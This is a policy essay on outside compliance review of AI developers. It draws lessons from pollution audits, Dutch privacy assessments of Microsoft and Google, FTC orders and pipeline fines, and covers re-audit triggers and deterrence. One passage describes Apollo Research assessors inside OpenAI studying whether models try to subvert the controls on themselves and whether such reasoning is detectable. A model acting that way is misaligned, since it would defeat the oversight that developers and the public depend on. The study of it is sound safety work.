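Most outside scrutiny of AI developers is model testing. A tester might spend a week trying to make a model help with a weapon. A compliance reviewer would check whether the company finished the tests it had promised before the release, and who approved the results. That reviewer needs dated records and interviews more than access to the model. OpenAI describes outside assessors as an independent layer of evaluation alongside its own work, which is mainly the tester's job. A model could pass every outside test even if its developer had skipped half of the promised safeguards.

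Few developers have promised a compliance review, though Anthropic (in version 2.2 of its policy) and G42 have. Illinois will require one from 2028. Under both Anthropic's plan and the Illinois law, the developer hires the reviewer. Even if the fee can't depend on the result, a reviewer who hopes to win next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

Some assessors avoid part of this problem by declining payment. METR has generally taken no money from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It still needs a developer's permission for access.

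In October 2025, METR also reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that the company's models might sabotage its work. METR judged whether the report's argument held up, not whether Anthropic had followed its policy. Under version 3.0 of that policy, Anthropic promises outside reviewers of a Risk Report a copy with few or no redactions. The public may see less, so readers have to rely on the reviewers to object if a redaction hides a weakness instead of a trade secret.

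### Employee-level access

The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 increased the pressure on OpenAI to let outsiders see more. The company brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of its failures. The letter relies on other people's reports, so it adds little evidence about the restrictions.

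Anthropic had already pledged to bring in independent evaluators and give them the same access as employees. On 12 September, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Taken literally, these promises would let an evaluator look up a test log or an internal message without asking the company for it. That matters for compliance review because a reviewer who must request documents can ask only for those they know exist.

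Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The principles include giving the company time to fix problems before the findings are published. This is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. It is harder to justify for a broken promise, such as a skipped pre-release test, because the company can no longer fix it and waiting would only delay disclosure.

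On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. They will evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The work on safeguards and monitoring could come close to a compliance review, because OpenAI makes promises about both in its framework. The assessment protocols cover a secure on-site workspace, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

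Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these arrangements in more detail. Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". They will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, during training, in tests and in internal use. They will also examine whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about doing so. Apollo Research has studied related questions with OpenAI before, so it has relevant skill, but it may also want to keep that working relationship.

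OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This right is valuable because readers can now find out whether the assessors saw only a small part of the company, which would make a favourable report mean much less.

Many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and welcomed the work as voluntary, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI said the programme fulfilled a separate set of commitments, the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz found this plausible. The critics seem right about the pledge, because most people wouldn't take employee-level access to mean access limited to an agreed scope. However, the programme is a pilot, and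 OpenAI could widen it. Outsiders can also hold Anthropic to the wording of the pledge.

None of this resembles the reformed system in Gujarat. OpenAI selected its own assessors and agreed the scope with them, and no second team repeats a sample of their work. Random assignment would be awkward because few organisations are qualified and each might need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. A public body could, for instance, assign an assessor to each developer for three years and pay it from a common fund. New York's new AI office will already collect money from large developers, so central payment would not require a new kind of levy.

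Back-checks would be harder to arrange at an AI developer than in Gujarat, where a second team could sample the same pipe again with the same equipment. At an AI developer, a second team could rerun a safety test if the company had kept that version of the model. It could also check a sample of approval records against the dates in the company's computer logs. If it repeated an interview, though, it could not count on getting the same answers.

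### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An assessor with broad access still depends on staff to explain the records and identify any that are missing. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and at least one of the dismissals involved contact with an assessor. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) sets out the different reasons the two sides gave.

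OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, but gave no more specific reason. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Korbak said he was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said the company had given him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety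 ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

These accounts conflict about motive, but much of what each side says could be true. Korbak may have broken a rule on confidential information while telling METR something it needed to know. An outsider would have to see the policy and the messages, and learn how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the same rule, to judge whether the dismissals were fair. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling such information, since a careless message could expose its security arrangements or another company's secrets.

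The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking openly, whichever account is right. The researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the case had weakened its culture of open disagreement on safety. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong may tell assessors as little as possible. California's whistleblower rules for AI developers offer limited help because they don't list private assessors such as METR among the recipients of disclosures.

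A company can reduce the uncertainty by deciding in advance what staff may tell an assessor. It could, for example, promise in writing not to discipline anyone for answering an assessor's questions inside the secure workspace, and leave the assessor responsible for keeping the answers confidential. OpenAI's November protocols have a section on discussions with employees. How much that section helps assessors will depend on whether staff believe it after what happened in October.

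## Repeat audits after the first approval

Apollo Research's findings will describe OpenAI as it was during the pilot, but the company will keep changing its models and safeguards. A re-audit checks the same commitments again, either on a schedule or after a change or incident. Regulators and large customers have re-audited software for years. Some re-audits led suppliers to fix nearly every problem on a long list, while others continued for years without stopping serious misconduct.

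### Trigger, scope and consequence

The hospital that never scheduled its deletions could be re-audited every January, whenever it buys a new records system, or after old files leak. The yearly audit is the hardest to avoid because nobody has to admit that anything has changed, but a problem that starts in February can last eleven months before the next audit. An audit triggered by a change can happen sooner, as long as somebody notices the change and considers it important. An audit triggered by an incident happens only after something has gone wrong.

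A repeat audit can check only the old findings or look for new problems as well. If the auditor checks only the old findings, the audit would confirm that the hospital now deletes its files on time, but a broader audit might also find that the hospital has started sending copies to another company, which keeps them indefinitely. Broader audits cost more, and an organisation may resent an auditor who keeps adding to the list of findings.

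A failed re-audit also needs a consequence. If the auditor just carries the failure forward to next January's report, the hospital can fail every year with little penalty.

### Microsoft Office in the Dutch government

The longest public series of re-audits began with *Impact assessment shows privacy risks Microsoft Office ProPlus Enterprise* (2018), by the Dutch consultancy Privacy Company. The company had carried out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) of the software for the Dutch justice ministry and found eight privacy risks in the installed version of Office. The ministry's vendor-management team, SLM Rijk, negotiates with Microsoft for about 300,000 government workstations. Later DPIAs concentrated on diagnostic data, the records of user activity that a program sends to its maker.

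In May 2019 Microsoft agreed to use this data for three purposes instead of eight, and to let the government audit it. Privacy Company then tested the software again. Its *New DPIA on Microsoft Office and Windows software* (2019) reported that Microsoft had dealt with all eight risks in the installed version, but found five high risks in the web and phone versions. At least three iPhone apps were sending data about their use to an American marketing company that specialised in predicting people's behaviour. SLM Rijk advised officials to avoid the web and phone versions for the time being.

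A year later, Privacy Company's *Assessment MS Office 365 Web & apps* (2020) found six high risks and three low ones in those versions. Microsoft had mistakenly believed that the new terms did not cover all the data from its phone apps. The web version had also begun sending diagnostic data from people's browsers since the previous test. Microsoft promised measures against all six high risks.

Privacy Company's *New DPIA for the Dutch government and universities on Microsoft Teams* describes a later assessment of Teams and two file-storage services. One high risk remained, because American authorities could compel Microsoft to hand over sensitive files unless the customer alone held the encryption keys.

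### Google in Dutch schools

Google was slower to agree. In June 2020, Privacy Company's DPIA of Google Workspace, a rival package of email and document software, found ten high risks. Eight remained in February 2021, even assuming Google did everything it had announced. SLM Rijk then consulted the Dutch data protection regulator under Article 36 of the GDPR. Privacy Company's *Dutch Government Consults Data Protection Authority on Privacy Risks of Google Workspace* (2021) quotes Google as saying at that point that it was "willing to assess the feasibility" of giving up its freedom to use diagnostic data for its own purposes.

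On 31 May 2021 the regulator warned schools to stop using Workspace before the new school year if nobody could solve the problems. *Update DPIA report Google Workspace for Education* (2021) gives 21 August as the start of that school year. More than half of Dutch primary schools used Workspace. By early August Google had agreed to deal with the other eight risks (Privacy Company, *Google mitigates 8 high privacy risks for Workspace for Education*, 2021). It later accepted a June 2023 deadline for the full set of measures.

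Nas and Terra (2024), in *Updated verification report Google Workspace Enterprise*, list each promise beside what Google did. Google had promised a tool that would let administrators inspect diagnostic data, and it built one, but the tool shows only the last 24 hours. Google had also promised to keep legal information permanently available to users but had not done so, and it committed to change the interface by a date withheld from the public version. Nas and Terra still rated all nine risks, counting transfers of data outside Europe, as mitigated or low. That rating may be right even though Google had not kept every promise.

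The same check found five new problems, which *New findings verification review Google Workspace Enterprise* (Nas and Terra, 2024) describes separately. For example, Google had added a feature that suggests text as people type, and had nudged users to leave it on. Another arose because European regulators had issued new guidance on scanning for child abuse images, so the assessment had to change even though the product had not. An auditor who checked only the old list would have missed all five. In *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science, 2023), the education minister told parliament that a DPIA is a continuous process because suppliers keep developing new functions.

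The good ratings also assume that schools take certain measures. Privacy Company's *Verification research Google Workspace for Education* tells them to block YouTube and similar services centrally, store files in the EU and write their own DPIAs. About 3,500 schools were using Workspace in March 2023, according to a note by the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science (2023). Privacy Company verified what Google had done, so its reports can't show how many schools chose the right settings.

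### Microsoft 365 Copilot

The series first covered generative AI in December 2024, when SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) reported four high risks in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other programs. Most arose because Microsoft had not explained clearly enough what it did with personal data. SLM Rijk had repeatedly invited Microsoft to propose measures but received no concrete commitments. It concluded that government bodies could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the law, though small pilots could continue. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025), Dutch university staff and students can use Copilot only if their institution permits it, and SURF, the sector's IT cooperative, advised institutions to refuse.

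Microsoft responded with a letter of commitments due by 4 April 2025, reproduced in Belghmidi's *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*. One commitment was easy to check. Microsoft would keep personal data used for diagnostics for no more than 18 months, apart from security and legal exceptions. Others were much looser. For example, Microsoft promised to "discuss" an approach to the accuracy of personal data in Copilot's answers and to "investigate options", which it could do without changing the product. De Ranitz wrote in *Microsoft Update* that Microsoft believed it had addressed all the concerns before the deadline.

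The re-audit was less favourable. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) lowered two of the four risks to low and two to medium. One medium risk was the 18-month retention period, Microsoft's clearest promise, which the assessors thought was too long even if Microsoft had kept to it exactly. The other was inaccurate or incomplete personal data in Copilot's answers. SURF allowed limited use, planned another assessment in six months, and warned that the medium risks could become high again.

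*DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) gives Microsoft's account of that next assessment. The advice was unchanged and the same two medium risks remained. Kimmijser presents this as support for using Copilot, which is fair, but it also means neither risk had fallen since September.

| Date of result | Product | Open risks | What the buyers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Office, installed version | 8 | Negotiated new terms |
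| July 2019 | Office, installed version | No known high risks | Used it with recommended settings |
| July 2019 | Office phone apps and some online features | 5 high | Advised against use |
| July 2020 | Office, web and phone versions | 6 high, 3 low | Obtained promises of measures |
| June 2020 | Google Workspace | 10 high, 3 low | Negotiated |
| February 2021 | Google Workspace | 8 high, 3 low | Consulted the regulator |
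| June 2023 | Google Workspace | No known high risks, but data transfers still under study | Continued use |
| December 2024 | Copilot | 4 high | Advised against use, except in small pilots |
| September 2025 | Copilot for education | 2 medium, 9 low | Advised restraint |

These ratings are one consultancy's judgements, and its standards can shift. In 2020 it rated an 18-month retention period for Office diagnostic data as a low risk.

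### The European Commission's Microsoft licence

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates the EU's own institutions, investigated their use of Microsoft software twice. In March 2020 it found several infringements and sent the institutions recommendations. In May 2021 it opened a second investigation, this time of the European Commission, because it had signs that some of its most serious concerns remained.

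The second investigation took almost three years. On 8 March 2024, the EDPS (2024) found that the Commission had not properly specified which personal data Microsoft could collect, for what purposes, or where it could send the data. Some of the EDPS's evidence came from the Dutch justice ministry's reports on the same or similar products. The EDPS ordered the Commission to suspend data flows to countries without EU-recognised protection from 9 December 2024, and to prove by the same date that it had corrected the other infringements.

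The Commission sent a compliance report three days before the deadline. After seven months of meetings and further documents, the Supervisor accepted that the Commission had remedied every infringement in the decision and closed the case (Wiewiórowski, 2025, *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission’s use of Microsoft 365*). The Commission had a new contract and, in the Supervisor's view, now controlled what happened to its data.

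The closure is weaker evidence than the Dutch tests, because Wiewiórowski relied on documents and counted measures that were "implemented or scheduled". After 9 December, some data had gone to countries without recognised protection. He accepted that these transfers were small and occasional, and that the Commission could rely on a public-interest exception. He set no date for another check. The EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025) warns that closing the case does not confirm that the Commission complies with rules outside the investigation.

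### Facebook's independent assessments

In August 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised an order against Facebook, which it had accused of sharing information that users had been led to believe was private. The order required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC for the assessments.

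In 2014 a researcher used a personality quiz to collect data about the people who installed it and their Facebook friends, then passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this in December 2015, and after the affair became a scandal in 2018 it estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Yet in its report on the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively, even though Facebook had found out during that period.

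An assessment can reach such a conclusion and still be called independent, because "independent" describes the assessor's relationship with the company, not who decided what to examine. In this kind of assessment, managers describe the company's controls and assert that they work. The assessor then tests the controls and gives an opinion on that assertion. PwC based its opinion on the privacy programme as Facebook's management had described it.

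Suppose one of the controls managers list is that every app developer must accept a policy against selling users' data. The assessor samples 50 developers, finds that all 50 clicked "accept", and passes the control. The assessor has reported the result honestly but hasn't checked whether any developer sold data.

A tougher assessor might not have prevented the Cambridge Analytica affair either. Facebook deliberately allowed apps to collect data about users' friends until 2015, so an assessor would have had to challenge a feature of the product.

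In July 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking the 2012 order. Facebook agreed to a $5 billion penalty and a new order, which a court approved in 2020. Under the new order, assessors must gather, sample and test evidence themselves, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. The FTC can approve or remove assessors. The order also added other triggers. Facebook must review the privacy risks of new or modified products, and must report incidents affecting at least 500 users to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days.

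The stricter assessments seem to find more problems. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had also broken the new order, citing gaps and weaknesses that the assessor had identified. Meta disputed the allegations. If the FTC is right, the company had not fixed problems that the assessor found.

### Rite Aid's facial recognition

The FTC placed Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, under an order in 2010 after accusing it of throwing customers' medical information into open dumpsters. The order required a security programme, with outside assessments every two years for 20 years. From 2012 to 2020 Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC's 2023 complaint, the system wrongly flagged customers, and staff followed them, searched them or told them to leave. False matches were more common in shops in mostly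 Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

The earlier order concerned the security of personal information, so its assessors had no clear duty to check whether a camera could tell two customers apart. But the FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had broken the order's security requirements by doing many security checks on its suppliers orally and keeping no record of them. Either the outside assessors missed this or the company didn't act on what they found.

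The 2023 order banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. It also required the company to monitor any similar biometric systems it used and to stop using any whose risks it could not control. Rite Aid closed its last shops in 2025, so nobody will learn how well those terms would have worked.

Journalists did much to expose the problems at both companies. In 2015, *The Guardian* reported on Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, and in 2020 Rite Aid switched off its cameras when Reuters was investigating them.

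### Did strong buyers make the difference?

The Dutch assessors tested Office itself by capturing the data it sent out and comparing that data with what Microsoft had told its customers, while PwC started from Facebook's list of controls. The Dutch assessors worked for the customers, whose staff and pupils bore the risk, and published their findings item by item, so later readers could see what had happened to each risk.

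None of this was enough by itself. Google had a detailed list of ten high risks in 2020 and fixed two, then agreed to fix the other eight within about ten weeks of the regulator's warning. The European Commission received recommendations in 2020 but left major problems in place until it faced an order with a deadline. In each case the supplier stayed the same while the pressure increased, so the threat of having to stop probably mattered a great deal. But other things changed too. In 2023, for instance, the EU recognised American data protection as adequate for certified companies, which solved part of the Commission's problem.

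Few customers have as much bargaining power as the Dutch government, which represented 300,000 workstations. A single school that threatened to leave Google would probably have had little effect, and in none of these cases did a small customer succeed alone. But size didn't guarantee success, since the first negotiations with Google achieved little even with the government and the universities taking part. Schools were also in a weak position because they already depended on Workspace and would have had to replace it over the summer. Refusing Copilot was much easier because most institutions had not yet adopted it. Buyers therefore have the most power before they rely on a product, which is a reason to schedule a re-audit before a pilot becomes a full rollout.

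Small customers can share some of the benefits. Many of Microsoft's changes to the installed version of Office applied worldwide. In 2020 Microsoft also improved its standard business terms, though it did not give other customers everything the Dutch government had won. The Commission has offered its improved contract to other EU institutions.

Another part of the objection is that the successful cases involved public bodies, which may be more willing to obey a regulator and publish embarrassing findings. This is partly true of the Commission, though it had not followed all the recommendations in 2020. But in the Dutch cases, the companies that had to change were private. Facebook's case also differed because the 2012 order protected individual users, who had no joint buyer to negotiate for them. Only the FTC could enforce that order, and an unfavourable assessment would not by itself have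 stopped any product.

### A trigger for models that change every few weeks

An AI developer that updates a model every three weeks releases about 17 versions a year, and a yearly audit examines only one of them. If a full audit takes four weeks, a single team can complete only 13 a year, and the company will have replaced each model by the time the team finishes auditing it. Neither a yearly audit nor a full audit of every version is practical on its own.

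Commitments about the developer's own practices, such as protecting model weights or keeping an internal reporting channel, don't need a new check for every model version. A yearly audit like the one Illinois will require suits them reasonably well. For commitments about a model's abilities and safeguards, changes to the model need to trigger the audits. The developer could run a short, fixed set of tests on every update and send the results to an outside assessor, who would begin a full re-audit if the results had changed enough.

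Developers should compare each new version with the last one that the assessor fully examined. Suppose a rise of ten points on a test of hacking ability triggers a re-audit, and each update adds four. If the developer compares each version only with the one before, no update will ever trigger a re-audit. Measured against the last audited version, the third update is 12 points higher and does trigger one. The tests should also cover the product people use, including its tools and special modes. Otherwise a developer could rely on an old evaluation for a much more capable product, as Google at first did with Deep Think.

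Test scores would not show other changes. For new customer accounts created after 25 March 2026, Microsoft turned on a setting that lets Copilot send some data to the United States, Canada or Australia when European data centres are busy (TechRadar's *This new Microsoft 365 Copilot feature could throw your GDPR compliance into*). This affects privacy even if Copilot's answers stay the same. A new data destination or default setting, access to new tools, or a new group of users should therefore trigger a check of the relevant safeguards, as should a serious incident or a failed safeguard. Checks at a set maximum interval, perhaps six months, would catch gradual changes that nobody had thought to measure.

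The assessor needs to see the developer's change log and have the power to start a re-audit, because a developer facing a launch date has a reason to call every change minor. If the new version fails the re-audit, the developer can often go back to the last version that passed. But the developer might need to release an urgent security fix before anyone has audited it. The rule could allow that if the fix contains no new features and the assessor examines it within a few days.

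## Fines, stop orders and other penalties

An assessor's finding changes little if ignoring it costs the company less than fixing the problem. Most laws try to prevent this with fines. Whether a fine is big enough depends on how much the company saves by breaking its promise and how likely it is to be caught.

### The deterrence calculation

Economists usually start from a simple condition. A company that cares only about money carries out a mitigation measure if

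C < p × L

where C is the cost of the measure, p is the chance that someone detects and proves the breach, and L is everything the company loses if that happens.

Suppose a replacement marsh would cost the invented quarry company $300,000, and the regulator catches one offender in five and fines those it catches $500,000 each. The company's expected fine is $100,000 (0.2 × $500,000), so on average it saves money by not planting the marsh. To change that, the regulator could raise the fine above $1.5 million or catch more than 60 per cent of offenders. It could also make offenders plant the marsh as well as pay the fine. Being caught would then cost the company $800,000, so catching more than 37.5 per cent of offenders would be enough ($300,000 ÷ $800,000).

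California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a company securities filing reported by Fortune in November. That is about $128,000 a minute, so the maximum fine equals just under eight minutes of revenue.

Revenue isn't profit, and Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter. It is fairer to compare the fine with what a developer would gain by breaking a particular promise. Suppose a new model would raise revenue of that size by only 1 per cent. Cutting outside testing from two weeks to three days would bring the launch forward by 11 days and add about $20 million in sales. Even if the state were certain to find out and to win the maximum, the fine would equal a twentieth of those sales.

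However, a legislator who looks only at the fine will underestimate L. Customers may leave a company that breaks its word, and talented staff may refuse to join it. An order to stop work can cost far more than any fine, because the loss grows with the size of the project. A company that breaks a promise on ten separate releases, with a 20 per cent chance of detection each time, has an 89 per cent chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Once it is caught, the regulator will probably watch it more closely and ask for larger fines.

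The condition can also overestimate deterrence, because the manager who skips the measure may have changed jobs before the fine arrives, and many managers have only a vague idea of p. The condition also applies only if the company could have complied, and a contractor working on a muddy hillside may not have been able to.

### Paper mills, factories and chemical companies

Some of the strongest evidence that fines work comes from American pulp and paper mills. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) estimated that one additional fine for water pollution cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Mills that were not fined responded almost as strongly as the mill that was. Shimshack and Ward suggest that a fine strengthens the regulator's reputation for being willing to penalise violations, so managers at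 other mills raise their own estimate of the risk. The study detected no effect from non-monetary sanctions.

About 98 per cent of these mills already complied with the limit on suspended solids, so a two-thirds fall in violations would mean going from two offenders in a hundred to fewer than one. American mills have to measure their discharges and report them regularly, so the regulator learns of many violations without an inspection. Fines would probably do less to enforce a commitment if nobody measured compliance with it.

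Inspections seem to matter less to large companies. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) found in *When and Why Do Plants Comply?* that paper mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions than other mills did.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in Gujarat that tested the effect of increasing inspections alone. It was separate from the reform of the state's pollution auditors. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. The regulator cited these plants for violations more than twice as often as the others, but their compliance rose only slightly.

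The deterrence condition helps to explain this, because the extra inspections raised the chance of detection mostly for violations less extreme than those that brought serious penalties. Duflo and colleagues found that the extra inspections did not help the regulator identify more plants with emissions above five times the limit. In the 2014 version of the study, they estimated that an extra inspection cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one.

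The regulator visited half the plants less than once a year, but it might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues calculated that the visits the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits, even though it had poor information about which plants were polluting. A regulator with a small budget should therefore first visit the plants most likely to be serious offenders, as long as it also makes enough random visits to find offenders it doesn't suspect.

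After a deadly chemical accident in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety commitments with no penalty for members who broke them. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) found that members improved more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (2002), a student newspaper, that the study covered 1,500 companies and accounted for plant size and type of product.

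The comparison cannot establish that Responsible Care made any company worse, because companies choose whether to join and those with a bad record have the most to gain from membership. But it is evidence against the idea that a public pledge and peer pressure are enough. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. Georgia-Pacific, a member company, told the student newspaper that it still considered the programme effective.

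The industry later added outside certification. King later observed in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that they discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. AI developers' voluntary commitments to the White House had little of either when Wang and colleagues scored them.

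### British Columbia acquires inspectors and fines

In British Columbia, Canada, developers' commitments were binding for years before there was much enforcement. The province's Environmental Assessment Office approves large projects by issuing certificates, which contain commitments that bind the developer for the life of the project. By April 2011 the office had approved 115 projects, mostly mines and energy schemes.

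*An Audit of the Environmental Assessment Office's Oversight of Certified Projects* (Auditor General of British Columbia, 2011) found that the office had never imposed a penalty. It relied largely on developers' own reports, which some developers never sent. Staff accepted a report as proof of compliance if it looked complete. The office tried site reviews on three projects between 2000 and 2004 and found and corrected some breaches, but then let the scheme lapse. Many commitments, such as one developer's agreement "to explore daycare options for local employees", would have been hard to enforce anyway.

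The office accepted all six of the auditor's recommendations. The Auditor General of British Columbia's *Follow-up Report* (2015) says the office had five full-time compliance staff and had carried out 23 field inspections in 2013/14. Its newer certificates were clearer, although 12 of the 17 still used the word "minimize", which can be hard to enforce without a number. The auditor checked that the office had made these changes but did not assess whether they worked.

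Fines became easier to impose under the Government of British Columbia's *Administrative Penalties (Environmental Assessment Act) Regulation* (2020), which lets the office, without going to court, fine a developer up to C$250,000 for breaching a certificate condition and up to C$100,000 for disobeying an order. The office can impose a separate fine for each day a breach lasts. When setting a fine, it must consider earlier breaches and any money the developer saved by the breach.

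### The Coastal GasLink pipeline

The first big test was Coastal GasLink, a 670-kilometre gas pipeline across the north of the province. Its 2014 certificate required the company to follow an environmental plan that included keeping eroded soil out of wetlands and streams, where it can clog fish habitat. Inspectors first raised problems with erosion in October 2020. That December, the office ordered the company to control the sediment and hire an independent auditor.

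| Fine announced | Amount | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | C$72,500 | Erosion and sediment |
| May 2022 | C$170,100 | Erosion and sediment |
| January 2023 | C$213,600 | Erosion and sediment, February 2022 |
| September 2023 | C$340,000 | Erosion and sediment, April and May 2022 |
| September 2023 | C$6,000 | False or misleading inspection records, October 2022 |
| September 2024 | C$590,000, in ten penalties | Erosion and sediment, April and May 2023 |
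| March 2026 | C$150,000, from a second regulator | Erosion and sediment, spring 2023 |

The first six rows total C$1,392,200 and come from the province's announcements, mainly Government of British Columbia (2024). The company called the error in its inspection records "unintentional and regrettable", according to a Tyee article reprinted in Indigenous Watchdog's *Current Problems* (2023).

Fines were only part of the enforcement. In July 2022 the company signed a compliance agreement covering about 100 kilometres of the route where it had not yet started construction. Before work could start there, an independent expert had to review detailed erosion plans and the office had to approve them (Government of British Columbia, 2022). In January 2023 the government reported improvements on site (Government of British Columbia, 2023).

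A weakness of the agreement was that the first order under it, in October 2022, let the company decide for itself when it was complying again (The Tyee, 2023). The company paused work in three areas on 28 October. An official who inspected the site found that some measures in the approved plans were missing and that the small dams for slowing runoff did not match their specifications "in every instance". Work had resumed by 31 October.

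Erosion controls failed again when the snow melted in spring 2023. The office issued a dozen stop-work orders between late April and the end of May, and this time its officers had to inspect a site before construction could restart. Some stretches stayed closed into July. The company began an outside review of its erosion plans for one of the closed areas.

### Better conduct or a cost of business?

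Coastal GasLink (2024) says that more than 500 people worked full time on erosion control at the height of construction, and that it has been "fully and consistently compliant" with the office's erosion requirements since autumn 2023. It is hard to credit the fines for that improvement, because the company finished building the pipeline in November 2023 and crews were no longer opening new ground. The worst season also came after the company had received three fines.

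The fines were small for a project of this size. CTV News' *TC Energy raises expected cost of Coastal GasLink project to $14.5B* reports the owner's cost estimate, and the seven fines in the table total about 0.01 per cent of it. If each of the 500 erosion workers cost C$500 a day, a modest figure assumed for illustration, the seven fines would have paid for about six days of their work. The ten penalties of September 2024 averaged C$59,000 each, less than a quarter of the maximum for one day's breach of one condition.

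The fines also came late. The office took about 16 months to fine the company for what inspectors saw in spring 2023, and by then the pipeline had been complete for ten months. Officials say these decisions are legally complex and need time, and no law or policy sets a deadline for them. But a late fine does little to protect the streams along the route, though it may make the next developer more careful.

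Critics quoted by The Narwhal say that the penalties are not enough of a deterrent. The evidence mostly supports them, but the last fine in the table, issued by the province's second regulator, is a serious complication. The decision behind it, the British Columbia Energy Regulator's *Administrative Finding* (2026), reports no evidence that the company broke the rules deliberately or gained economically from doing so. Crews had filled the pipeline route with soil mixed with snow, which slumped when the snow melted and buried a stream the company had classed as fish-bearing. If the company saved nothing by working this way, the cause may have been poor workmanship, and a larger fine might have changed less than the deterrence condition predicts.

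The company asked the second regulator to reduce its penalty because it had already paid so much to the first. The regulator refused but imposed only C$150,000, although the maximum for a single contravention was C$500,000. It accepted that the damage was temporary and that nobody had found evidence of acute harm to fish.

The fines look like a minor cost of business, but the stop-work orders visibly changed what the company did. It is unknown whether the orders improved its erosion control for long, because the company finished construction before its controls went through another spring.

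The province can impose much larger penalties. It fined the mining company Teck Resources nearly C$15.5 million in one case, according to the Times Colonist's *B.C.'s corporate polluters are paying massive fines*. Regulators elsewhere in Canada also still impose small fines for neglected plans. The Canada Energy Regulator (2025) fined Trans Mountain, another pipeline company, C$196,000 for failing to carry out measures in its environmental protection plan around the time of a storm nearly two years earlier.

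### Missing and ignored data protection assessments

Regulators find it easiest to punish an organisation that never wrote a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), because they don't have to judge the quality of the assessment. In 2020 Finland's regulator fined a water company, Kymen Vesi, €16,000 for tracking employees through their vehicles without a DPIA. In 2024 the ICO, the UK regulator, reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Essex for using facial recognition to take canteen payments before assessing the risks. The school paid no fine. The ICO generally avoids fining public bodies, since fines would take money from the services they provide.

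When an organisation ignores an assessment, regulators usually penalise it for the underlying breaches rather than for ignoring the assessment. The Dutch tax office kept a list of suspected fraudsters that included more than 270,000 people. An internal assessment in early 2019 found that the list broke data protection law, but the office went on using it until February 2020. The Dutch regulator fined the office €3.7 million in 2022. Most of the fine was for breaches such as having no legal basis for the list and keeping inaccurate data. Another €450,000 of it was for waiting more than a year before asking the office's own data protection officer for advice on the risks.

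Under European law, a company that fails to write a required data protection impact assessment (DPIA) can be fined up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Those limits double for breaches of the basic principles, such as keeping data too long. A hospital that wrote a DPIA but never scheduled its deletions could therefore face a higher maximum fine than one that deleted everything on time without writing a DPIA.

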